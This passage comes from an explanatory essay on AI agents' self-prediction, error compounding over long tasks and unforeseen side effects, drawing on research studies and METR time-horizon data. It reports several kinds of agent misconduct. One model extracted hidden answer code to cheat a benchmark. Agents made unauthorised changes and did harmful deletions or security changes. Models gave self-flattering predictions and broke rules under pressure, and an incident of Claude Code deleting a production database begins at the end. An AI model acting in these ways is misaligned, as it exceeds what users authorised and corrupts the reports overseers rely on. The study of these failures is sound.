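Suppose also that each success saves two hours of work and each failure takes three hours to repair. Based on the agent's estimate, the employee would expect to save 77 × 2 − 23 × 3 = 85 hours. With only 22 successes, the employee instead loses 190 hours (22 × 2 − 78 × 3 = −190). Approving these plans saves time only if more than 60% of them succeed, so the agent's estimate leads the employee to approve them when they should be rejected.

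An employee who keeps a record of the outcomes can correct this error fairly easily. After enough plans, the employee will learn that "77%" from this agent means about 22%, and can stop approving its plans. But the employee would then also reject the 22 plans that would have worked. To keep those, the employee needs the agent to give higher estimates to the plans that will succeed than to the ones that will fail.

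The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task that succeeded than to a randomly chosen task that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the agent ranks every success above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that gives every plan a 22% estimate could be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5.

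Kaddour and colleagues measured how well agents' estimates of success predicted the outcome. Before the attempts, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. After ordinary reviews of the finished work, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The differences are within the margin of error, but seeing the work did not help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how difficult the task was. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and warned that it might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking change, but the change failed.

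So agents do have some foresight when they plan, and an employee may learn more from the specific risk an agent names than from its percentage. A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much with the percentages. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

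The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of tasks. An agent that gives every task a 70% chance will look badly overconfident on hard tasks and too cautious on easy ones. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are hard. The AUROC figures are also imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks. But the overconfidence is too large and consistent to be explained by chance in the sample.

### Whether an agent acts as it predicts

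An employee may also want to know how the agent will behave. For example, the agent might say that if the archive fills up, it will stop and ask. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such statements contain knowledge that only the model has. They used nine models and nine evaluations of behaviour, including lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

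One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The model then predicted these rates, and the evaluation calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no relation.

When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model only a description of the situation, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour. Including the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

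The last comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the random error in each. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, checking each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. A model that says "I would stop and ask" therefore seems to be describing what AI assistants tend to do, and giving very little information about itself in particular.

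Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. From a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. They may have believed these answers, in which case they were honest but wrong. Either way, an employee worried about harm could remove much of the bias by asking what a typical agent would do in the model's position.

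In the evaluations with tools, the models saw only the opening situation, so they may have predicted poorly partly because a long series of actions is hard to forecast. An agent that states a plan at the start of a job has the same problem.

A sincere general commitment also allows for exceptions. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. They then gave each model a scenario from one of 12 regulated fields, had it choose an action, and challenged its choice. Another language model rated the strength of the original commitment from 1 to 5, and all 5,760 runs scored at least 4.

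In the standard configuration, Gemma still broke the rules after the challenge in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. The models' firm promise to follow the rules was therefore a fair guide to what they would usually do. But every model made that promise in every run, so it could not help an employee tell which runs would go wrong.

Kang and colleagues asked their question before the models had seen the scenario. They acknowledge that a more specific question, such as "What will you do if your manager tells you to skip this check?", might produce more informative answers. They also used multiple-choice scenarios, which leave out most of the small decisions an agent makes during a real job.

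### Whether better agents would foresee more

There are good reasons to expect more capable or better-trained agents to foresee somewhat more of their own execution. A more capable agent would probably think of checking the scheduled jobs. It would also succeed more often, which reduces overconfidence even if its estimates stay the same, since a prediction of 99% is only four points too high for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. Developers have already released stronger models than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested.

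The evidence on whether self-knowledge improves with capability is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence appeared to be falling within the Claude family but showed no trend among the Llama or GPT models.

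Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models, the most advanced available, predict their own behaviour better than smaller models do. On the four evaluations that allowed this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest gain. Where the frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better, so they seem to have learned more about AI assistants in general.

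Training an agent directly on its forecasts looks more promising. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. At every step, the agent stated the probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for the estimate was 1 − (c − Y)², plus some smaller terms, where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

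Under this rule, an accurate estimate earns the agent the highest expected reward. Suppose the agent's real chance of success is 20%. If it says 90%, its expected reward is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9²) = 0.35. If it says 20%, its expected reward is 1 − (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.84.

Before training, the agent's estimates at the first step had an AUROC of 0.562. Training raised this to between 0.642 and 0.700 across four versions of the reward. The agent gave these estimates after choosing its first action but before seeing any result, so training improved its foresight at about the time a person would be reading its plan. The agent completed about as many tasks after training as before.

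The gain came from the agent recognising which tasks it would probably fail. When it attempted the same task several times, its first estimates still did not distinguish the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Hathidara did see some early ability to do this in a second simulation, TextWorld. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare, which an employee could also work out from a record of past outcomes. It is not yet known whether training on short household tasks in a simulation would help an agent on a company's file server.

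Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own past actions. The models got better at the predictions they had practised, but the gains did not spread widely to other kinds of behaviour. Training also changed how the models acted, so their new predictions partly described how they had acted before the training.

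A record of an agent's past behaviour may be more useful to the employee than to the agent. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own results from other situations, its predictions correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour. A different model's predictions of that behaviour, based on the same results, correlated at 0.28. An employee who wants to predict an agent's behaviour should therefore look at what it has done on similar jobs before asking it to describe itself.

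None of these experiments tested whether agents could predict side effects such as the stopped payroll. Predicting success is probably easier, because the agent knows the goal and can think about what might block it. To foresee a side effect, it has to think of something outside the task that its actions might change. More capable agents will probably be better at this too, but people will also give them longer jobs, in which more of the work depends on results that nobody has seen yet.

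## How errors build up over a long task

Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the agent on the file server judges each of its six steps 97% likely to go right, and those estimates are accurate. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six go right is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. For sixty such steps, it is about 16%. So an honest agent can have good reason to expect each step of a long plan to work, even though the whole plan will probably fail.

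Error compounding means that the longer a task is, the less likely an agent is to complete it without a mistake. The problem is worse when one error causes others.

### The chance of a faultless run

The simplest model of error compounding assumes that the agent has the same probability p of getting each step right, that its result on one step does not affect the next, and that it never repairs a mistake, so a single error makes the whole task fail. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ.

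To find the number of steps n at which the chance of a faultless run falls to s, set pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so n = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | Steps at an 80% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

If an agent has the same probability p of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, and any error fails the task, then its chance of completing n steps is p^n. The task length it can complete 80% of the time is therefore about 0.32 of the length it can complete 50% of the time. This ratio is the same at any accuracy, because ln p cancels out and leaves ln 0.8 / ln 0.5.

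On the file server, deleting the originals takes nine hundred commands. An agent that composed each one separately with 99.9% accuracy would have a 41% chance of getting them all right. At 99% accuracy, its chance would be about one in 8,500.

A real agent would more likely write a short script that issues all nine hundred commands, so the steps would no longer be independent. If the script is right, every deletion is right, but a single wrong folder name may cause the agent to delete nine hundred wrong files.

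### Accuracy during a run

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant during a run. To measure execution alone, they supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the model didn't have to decide what to do next or recall facts from its training. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

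Five of the seven models in the main test were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This kept one early slip from lowering every later score. Accuracy still fell as the run went on.

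The decline in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the prompt and the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at that turn than at the start, so length explained part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased.

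In very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, accuracy at turn 100 was nearly perfect with an error-free history but fell when the history contained errors. For these models, earlier errors explained almost all of the decline over 100 turns. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

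The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer to those answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy.

Self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for the many current agents that use reasoning models. But an agent on a file server can't ignore its history as easily, because it needs to know which folders it has already copied. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

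### Hard steps and recovery

If an agent's earlier mistakes mislead it, one remedy is to hide them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried this on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of checkers in a row swap places. With 12 checkers on each side, the solution takes 168 moves. *LEAD* used a fresh session for every move. Besides the strategy, each session received only the current board, and it had to produce the next move and the resulting board.

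This generally worked better than letting the model make many moves in one session. But if one session produced a wrong board, the next had no way to detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

The errors were also concentrated on a few moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on some the model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to leave out one checker from a long row of red ones when it wrote out the new board. Different models had trouble with different moves.

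Average accuracy doesn't show whether errors are concentrated on a few hard moves. Suppose a model always gets 167 moves right and has a 40% chance of getting one other move right. Its average accuracy is 99.6%. If every move had that accuracy, the model would complete a faultless run 55% of the time, but its actual chance is 40%.

A common way to reduce errors is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. This corrects occasional slips, but it fails when the model's usual answer is wrong. With 12 checkers on each side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle one move at a time, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%.

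Pushkin and Abbé's own method also prompts the model for each move several times. If the answers disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one, and the method takes a vote on the results. Planning ahead can show the model that a mistaken board leads to a contradiction. Success rose to 56%, and o4-mini solved the larger puzzle, with 13 checkers on each side, 76% of the time.

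GPT-5.2 got one difficult move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. So a model may be able to do a step it often gets wrong if it approaches the step differently.

At 12 checkers, the method used about 15 times as much text as making one move at a time. It also accepts a wrong answer if all the first attempts agree on it. This happened often enough in the hardest puzzles that the researchers had to increase the number of first attempts to 70.

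### From steps to hours

Steps are an awkward unit for real work, because one step might list a folder and another might rewrite a program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%.

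The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard rate could explain such results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is its 50% horizon. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. T is like the half-life of a radioactive material, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

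The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the figures combine people of different ability.

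Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that lets the hazard change during a task. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/T)^κ), where T is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for people.

This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026. He puts κ at about 0.6 for agents. The three curves give these chances of success:

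| Length of task | Constant hazard | Agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If the hazard declines during a task, long tasks look more likely to succeed, and short ones less likely, than they would under a constant hazard. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would fail a one-hour task 16% of the time instead of 7%.

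METR's data can't establish that agents settle into a task and correct their mistakes as they go. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, without recording when a run went wrong, and its curves compare different tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if no agent ever corrected anything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

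The time a human needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

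Hamilton's finding that the hazard falls is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls, because the tasks were different. The models in Sinha and colleagues' study repeated one operation and received no sign that a total was wrong. METR's agents work on varied tasks and can often run a program to see whether it works.

### What METR's horizons add

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be 5 hours 9 minutes under a constant hazard and about 2 hours 25 minutes under Ord's value of κ.

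The comparison is rough because METR fits a different curve. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, and a few failures on very short tasks can flatten it. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The Mythos figures show that tasks must be much shorter for an agent to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%, but they aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

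The choice of curve matters more when the required reliability is higher. An employee might want a 99% chance of success before letting an agent delete company files. If the agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, whereas κ = 0.6 gives less than one minute. Ord calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found models weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

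OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, giving about 5% and 21% for the longer tasks. Success therefore fell less steeply with length than it would under a constant hazard.

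The longer tasks may also have been different kinds of work from the shorter ones. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI's figures partly support him, since its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks even in October. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, so they are probably unlike most jobs an employee would give an agent.

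### How runs get longer

Compounding also gives reason for optimism, because small gains in accuracy per step can make error-free runs much longer. If a model's accuracy on each step improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the length of run with a 50% chance of no error doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277, even though the second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first. Sinha and colleagues make this argument against judging progress by short tests, on which it might seem to be slowing.

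They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could do no more than six. GPT-5 did 2,176 with reasoning, and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432. Several generations of models have appeared since.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent mistypes a folder name, the command returns an error and the agent tries again. The simple model is too pessimistic because it treats the typo as the end of the run. If an agent repairs a fraction c of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − c). With 99% accuracy per step and nine in ten errors repaired, this rate is 0.1%, and the run length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693.

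Telling an agent to check its own work does not reliably bring this benefit. When Sinha and colleagues had models recheck their totals at every turn, the Gemma models did better at first, but the checking used up their context window and they later did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

### False beliefs

A mistake is easier to repair when it produces an error message, but some mistakes produce none. If a model's running total is 40 too high after the fifth of a hundred additions, it will still be 40 too high at the end, even if the model does every later addition perfectly. Only the first four totals will be correct, although the model did 99 of the additions correctly.

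If the agent on the file server uses the wrong address for the archive, the copy command fails, and the agent either finds the right address or reports that it can't continue. If it instead relies on the outdated index, no command fails, and it archives the contracts that had to stay.

The second error is harder to notice because the agent's later checks don't test the belief that is wrong. Verifying a copy shows that it matches the original, but not whether the original had to stay. Asking three more agents to check the list would not help if they all used the same index. The final report would be sincere and agree with the trajectory. To find the mistake, someone would need information from outside the run, such as the auditors' letter.

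An overconfident agent is also unlikely to look for such information. As agents get better at repairing errors that produce messages, false beliefs will probably account for a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 errors produce a message and ten do not. If the agent learns to repair 90% of the first kind, nine of those will remain, along with all ten of the others.

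Benchmark success rates don't measure the harm from either kind of error. An agent that stops because the archive is full fails the task, and so does one that deletes the contracts. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 jobs and stops with a clear message in the other 20, each of which takes an employee half an hour to sort out. Another completes 90, but five of its ten failures each destroy files that take 40 hours to restore. The second agent has the higher success rate, but employees spend at least 200 hours repairing the damage from its failures, compared with ten hours sorting out the first agent's.

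A run can also pass a benchmark in a way the benchmark's designers would not accept. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

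## Side effects the plan did not mention

An agent can also carry out every step of its plan correctly and still do damage, as in the version of the file-server story where the payroll stopped. Whether the plan should have mentioned the damage depends on what the agent expected and what it could have found out.

### Four kinds of effect

An intended means is something the agent brings about because it helps reach the goal. A foreseen side effect is one the agent expects but doesn't need. An unforeseen side effect is one the agent doesn't expect but could have discovered with a reasonable search. An unforeseeable side effect is one that no reasonable search would have revealed before the agent acted.

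| Kind of effect | Example on the file server |
|---|---|
| Intended means | The originals disappear from the server, which frees the space |
| Foreseen side effect | The copying slows the server for everyone else for an afternoon |
| Unforeseen side effect | The payroll job stops because the pay tables are gone |
| Unforeseeable side effect | Another department decides that night to store its video recordings in the archive, and finds that the agent's files have taken the space |

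Whether a side effect is foreseeable depends on who is looking for it. If the payroll job ran on a computer the agent couldn't reach, and nobody had documented it, the agent could not have found it, but the payroll clerk might have spotted the problem immediately.

### Expecting an effect without intending it

Bratman illustrates the difference between intending and expecting with two bomber pilots. The strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory to weaken the enemy, and expects the explosion to kill the children in the school next door. The terror bomber attacks to kill the children, because he thinks their deaths will make the enemy surrender. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them. If the children left before the raid, he would try to find out where they had gone, while the strategic bomber would have no reason to.

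The same test works on the file server. The agent expects the copying to slow the server, but if the server stays fast, the agent won't try to slow it down. If deleting the originals frees no space, however, the agent will look for another way to free some.

Cohen and Levesque express this idea in formal logic. On their account, an intention involves a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never will. In their example, a patient goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. If the dentist turns out to have a painless method, the patient doesn't seek pain elsewhere. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, so the patient didn't intend it.

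In their logic, though, an agent that chooses a future also chooses everything it believes that future contains. The patient has accepted the pain without intending it. The agent on the file server has likewise accepted an afternoon of slow service on behalf of other people, and nobody consulted them.

A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take to reach its goal, so it can include everything the agent intends and still leave out a disruption the agent fully expects as a side effect. If an employee asks "Do you intend to disrupt anyone's work?", the agent can truthfully answer no. The employee should instead ask what the agent expects to happen to other people's work.

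### Ignorance and error

In his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert K. Merton analysed why people fail to anticipate the effects of their actions. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, he identified five reasons, of which ignorance and error are the most common.

The agent that stopped the payroll acted in ignorance. Merton pointed out that ignorance is often a reasonable choice, since finding things out takes time and people have a limited amount of it. Error includes misjudging the situation and habitually assuming that what worked before will work again. For example, an agent might archive the pay tables because files that nobody has opened for a year are usually safe to move.

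Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider other consequences. An agent focused on freeing space could fail in a similar way. The fourth source is basic values, which can make people feel bound to act whatever the consequences. The last is predictions that change the behaviour they describe. For example, if the agent announces that the archive will be full by Friday, other departments may rush to use it and fill it by Wednesday.

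He also warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are always bad. For example, with the old files gone, the server's nightly backup might finish an hour earlier, a welcome effect that nobody planned.

### Why a plan cannot list everything it leaves alone

An employee might ask for a plan that lists everything the agent will leave unchanged. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, which shows why such a list would be impractically long. They wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the results of actions. The program can conclude that a box is at the door if it has a statement that a robot moved the box there. But it needs another statement, that moving boxes doesn't change the colour of walls, to conclude that the walls are still white.

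For n actions and m facts about the world, the program may need as many as n × m such statements. For six steps on a file server and 10,000 facts about the company's systems, it could need up to 60,000, and nearly all of them would be pointless to read.

One way around the problem is to assume that everything stays the same except what the steps mention. People read plans this way too, which is why a six-line plan can be useful. But readers then can't tell why something was left out. If a plan doesn't mention the payroll, the agent may have checked that the payroll won't be affected, or it may never have thought about it.

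*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a related problem in training. A robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it has no reason to avoid the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also need one for everything else in the room.

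Amodei and colleagues considered giving a robot a general penalty for changing its environment. If the penalty depends on how much the environment differs from its starting state, the robot may try to prevent changes that other people are making. It is better to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then maximise R − λd, where R is its reward for the task, d is the difference between those two outcomes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

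Defining d sensibly is difficult. Deleting 40,000 obsolete files changes far more data than deleting one pay table, but may matter far less.

Language models have made part of this problem easier, because they already know that people don't want their vases broken. But *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list the actions that are off-limits, so an agent still has to infer from context what a particular user wants left alone. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that listing every constraint would be infeasible and would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language.

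### Changes that nobody requested

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents go beyond a request. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 office tasks. Each task gives the agent an ordinary request and a simulated mailbox, calendar and ticket system (a list of open support problems). The researchers specified in advance which changes each request authorises. A program extracts every successful change from the record of the agent's actions and flags any that were not authorised, except for bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. It separately checks whether the agent did what the user asked.

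One request was to answer a client's urgent email about a technical fault that also had an open ticket in the ticket system. Four of the 11 models tested replied to the client and then, without being asked, commented on the ticket.

Across all 2,211 runs, agents met the goal in 89.2% and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Source of risk in the task | Runs with an unauthorised change |
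|---|---|
| The request could refer to more than one thing | 38.8% |
| A related item invites extra work | 11.0% |
| The agent could mistake one item for another | 7.8% |
| The change could spread to other people or items | 6.5% |

In an ambiguous task, the user might ask the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agents' instructions were to ask a question in such cases, and SABench counts any change an agent makes before asking as unauthorised.

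Models with similar success rates made unauthorised changes at very different rates. Qwen 3.5 Plus met the goal in 90.5% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 25.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal in 85.6% and made unauthorised changes in 5.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had even closer success rates, 87.6% and 88.1%, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs. A company that compared only the success rates of those two would not see that DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes about three times as often.

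The researchers also report that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The ambiguous tasks inflate that figure, because they have no goal to meet and so every run on them counts as successful. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

People can also disagree about what a request covers. Three people judged 106 possible changes without knowing how SABench had classified them. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and the majority matched SABench's classification on 72 of those. If SABench counted only changes visible to people outside the workspace, the overall rate would fall from 15.2% to 7.6%.

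An agent may foresee a change that it isn't authorised to make. If it comments on a ticket, for example, it presumably knows it is doing so and could have included the comment in a plan. The researchers tested something close to this on 115 of the tasks by instructing three models to list all their intended changes before making any. Qwen's rate of unauthorised changes fell from 24.3% to 13.0%. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 each fell by about five percentage points, which could be due to chance.

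Nobody read these lists before the agents acted, so the test doesn't show how many of the changes a user would have caught. Telling the agents to stop and ask before changing anything the user hadn't named, or anything visible to outsiders, worked better. It reduced the rates to between 5% and 12%, but the share of tasks the agents completed also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Severe harm from ordinary requests

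SABench records whether a change was authorised but does not measure how much harm it did. Jones and colleagues looked for serious harm by agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. They started from 66 harmless tasks in an existing benchmark. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and slightly reworded the request to make them more likely, without asking for them. An agent carried out the reworded request, and other models judged whether it had done harm. If it hadn't, the request could be revised again, for up to ten rounds.

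In one task, the user wanted an account with limited access to a server. After a subtle rewording of the request, the agent turned on password logins for the entire server, which made the server easier to attack.

The search found runs in which Claude 4.5 Haiku did harm from up to 72.5% of its starting points on operating-system tasks, and up to 60.8% on tasks that involved several applications. These figures cover only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original wording. In a smaller sample with the more capable Claude 4.5 Opus, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%. Human reviewers agreed with 79.5% of the verdicts of harm they checked.

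These percentages measure how often a persistent search can find a harmful wording. Ordinary users would use such wordings much less often. But the same wordings also led other models to cause harm. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed examples to seven other agents, running each three times, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the examples led to harm at least once. Agents repeatedly deleted too much when given vague requests to clean something up. "Free some space on the file server" is a request of that kind.

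Jones and colleagues count only harm that the agent worked towards because it had misread the request, which excludes slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". The agent that turned on password logins meant to do so, and a detailed, honest plan would have included that step. A reviewer who understood server security could then have objected.

In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to find runs that complete the task but also do harm, which they call harmful success. Each task has two hidden tests, one for whether the agent did what the user asked and one for a particular harm. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. The script must not add the same content again if someone runs it twice. The agent's script meets this requirement by emptying the source file after the merge.

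Chen and colleagues built the benchmark with older models and then tested four stronger ones:

| Model | Completed the task | Completed the task and did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% |

On average, the models completed 95.1% of the tasks, and in 58.2% they both completed the task and did the harm. Chen and colleagues selected the 150 tasks from a pool in which earlier agents had already succeeded and done harm, so these are not typical failure rates. Some of the tasks may also be unfair, since human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 to be valid. Still, the stronger models often did the same harms as the weaker ones.

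The emptied file also shows why it is hard to tell from the result what an agent foresaw. According to a comment in its script, the agent emptied the file intentionally, to avoid adding the content again. But the result looks like a side effect, because the user lost the contents of a file that the user hadn't asked the agent to alter.

The harm tests run as soon as the agent finishes, so they would miss a delayed effect such as the payroll failure. SABench would also miss it, because it checks the changes the agent made, not their consequences.

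### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data and machine-learning engineering. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the system behind DataTalks.Club's course platform, including the database. Grigorev describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases and networks. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

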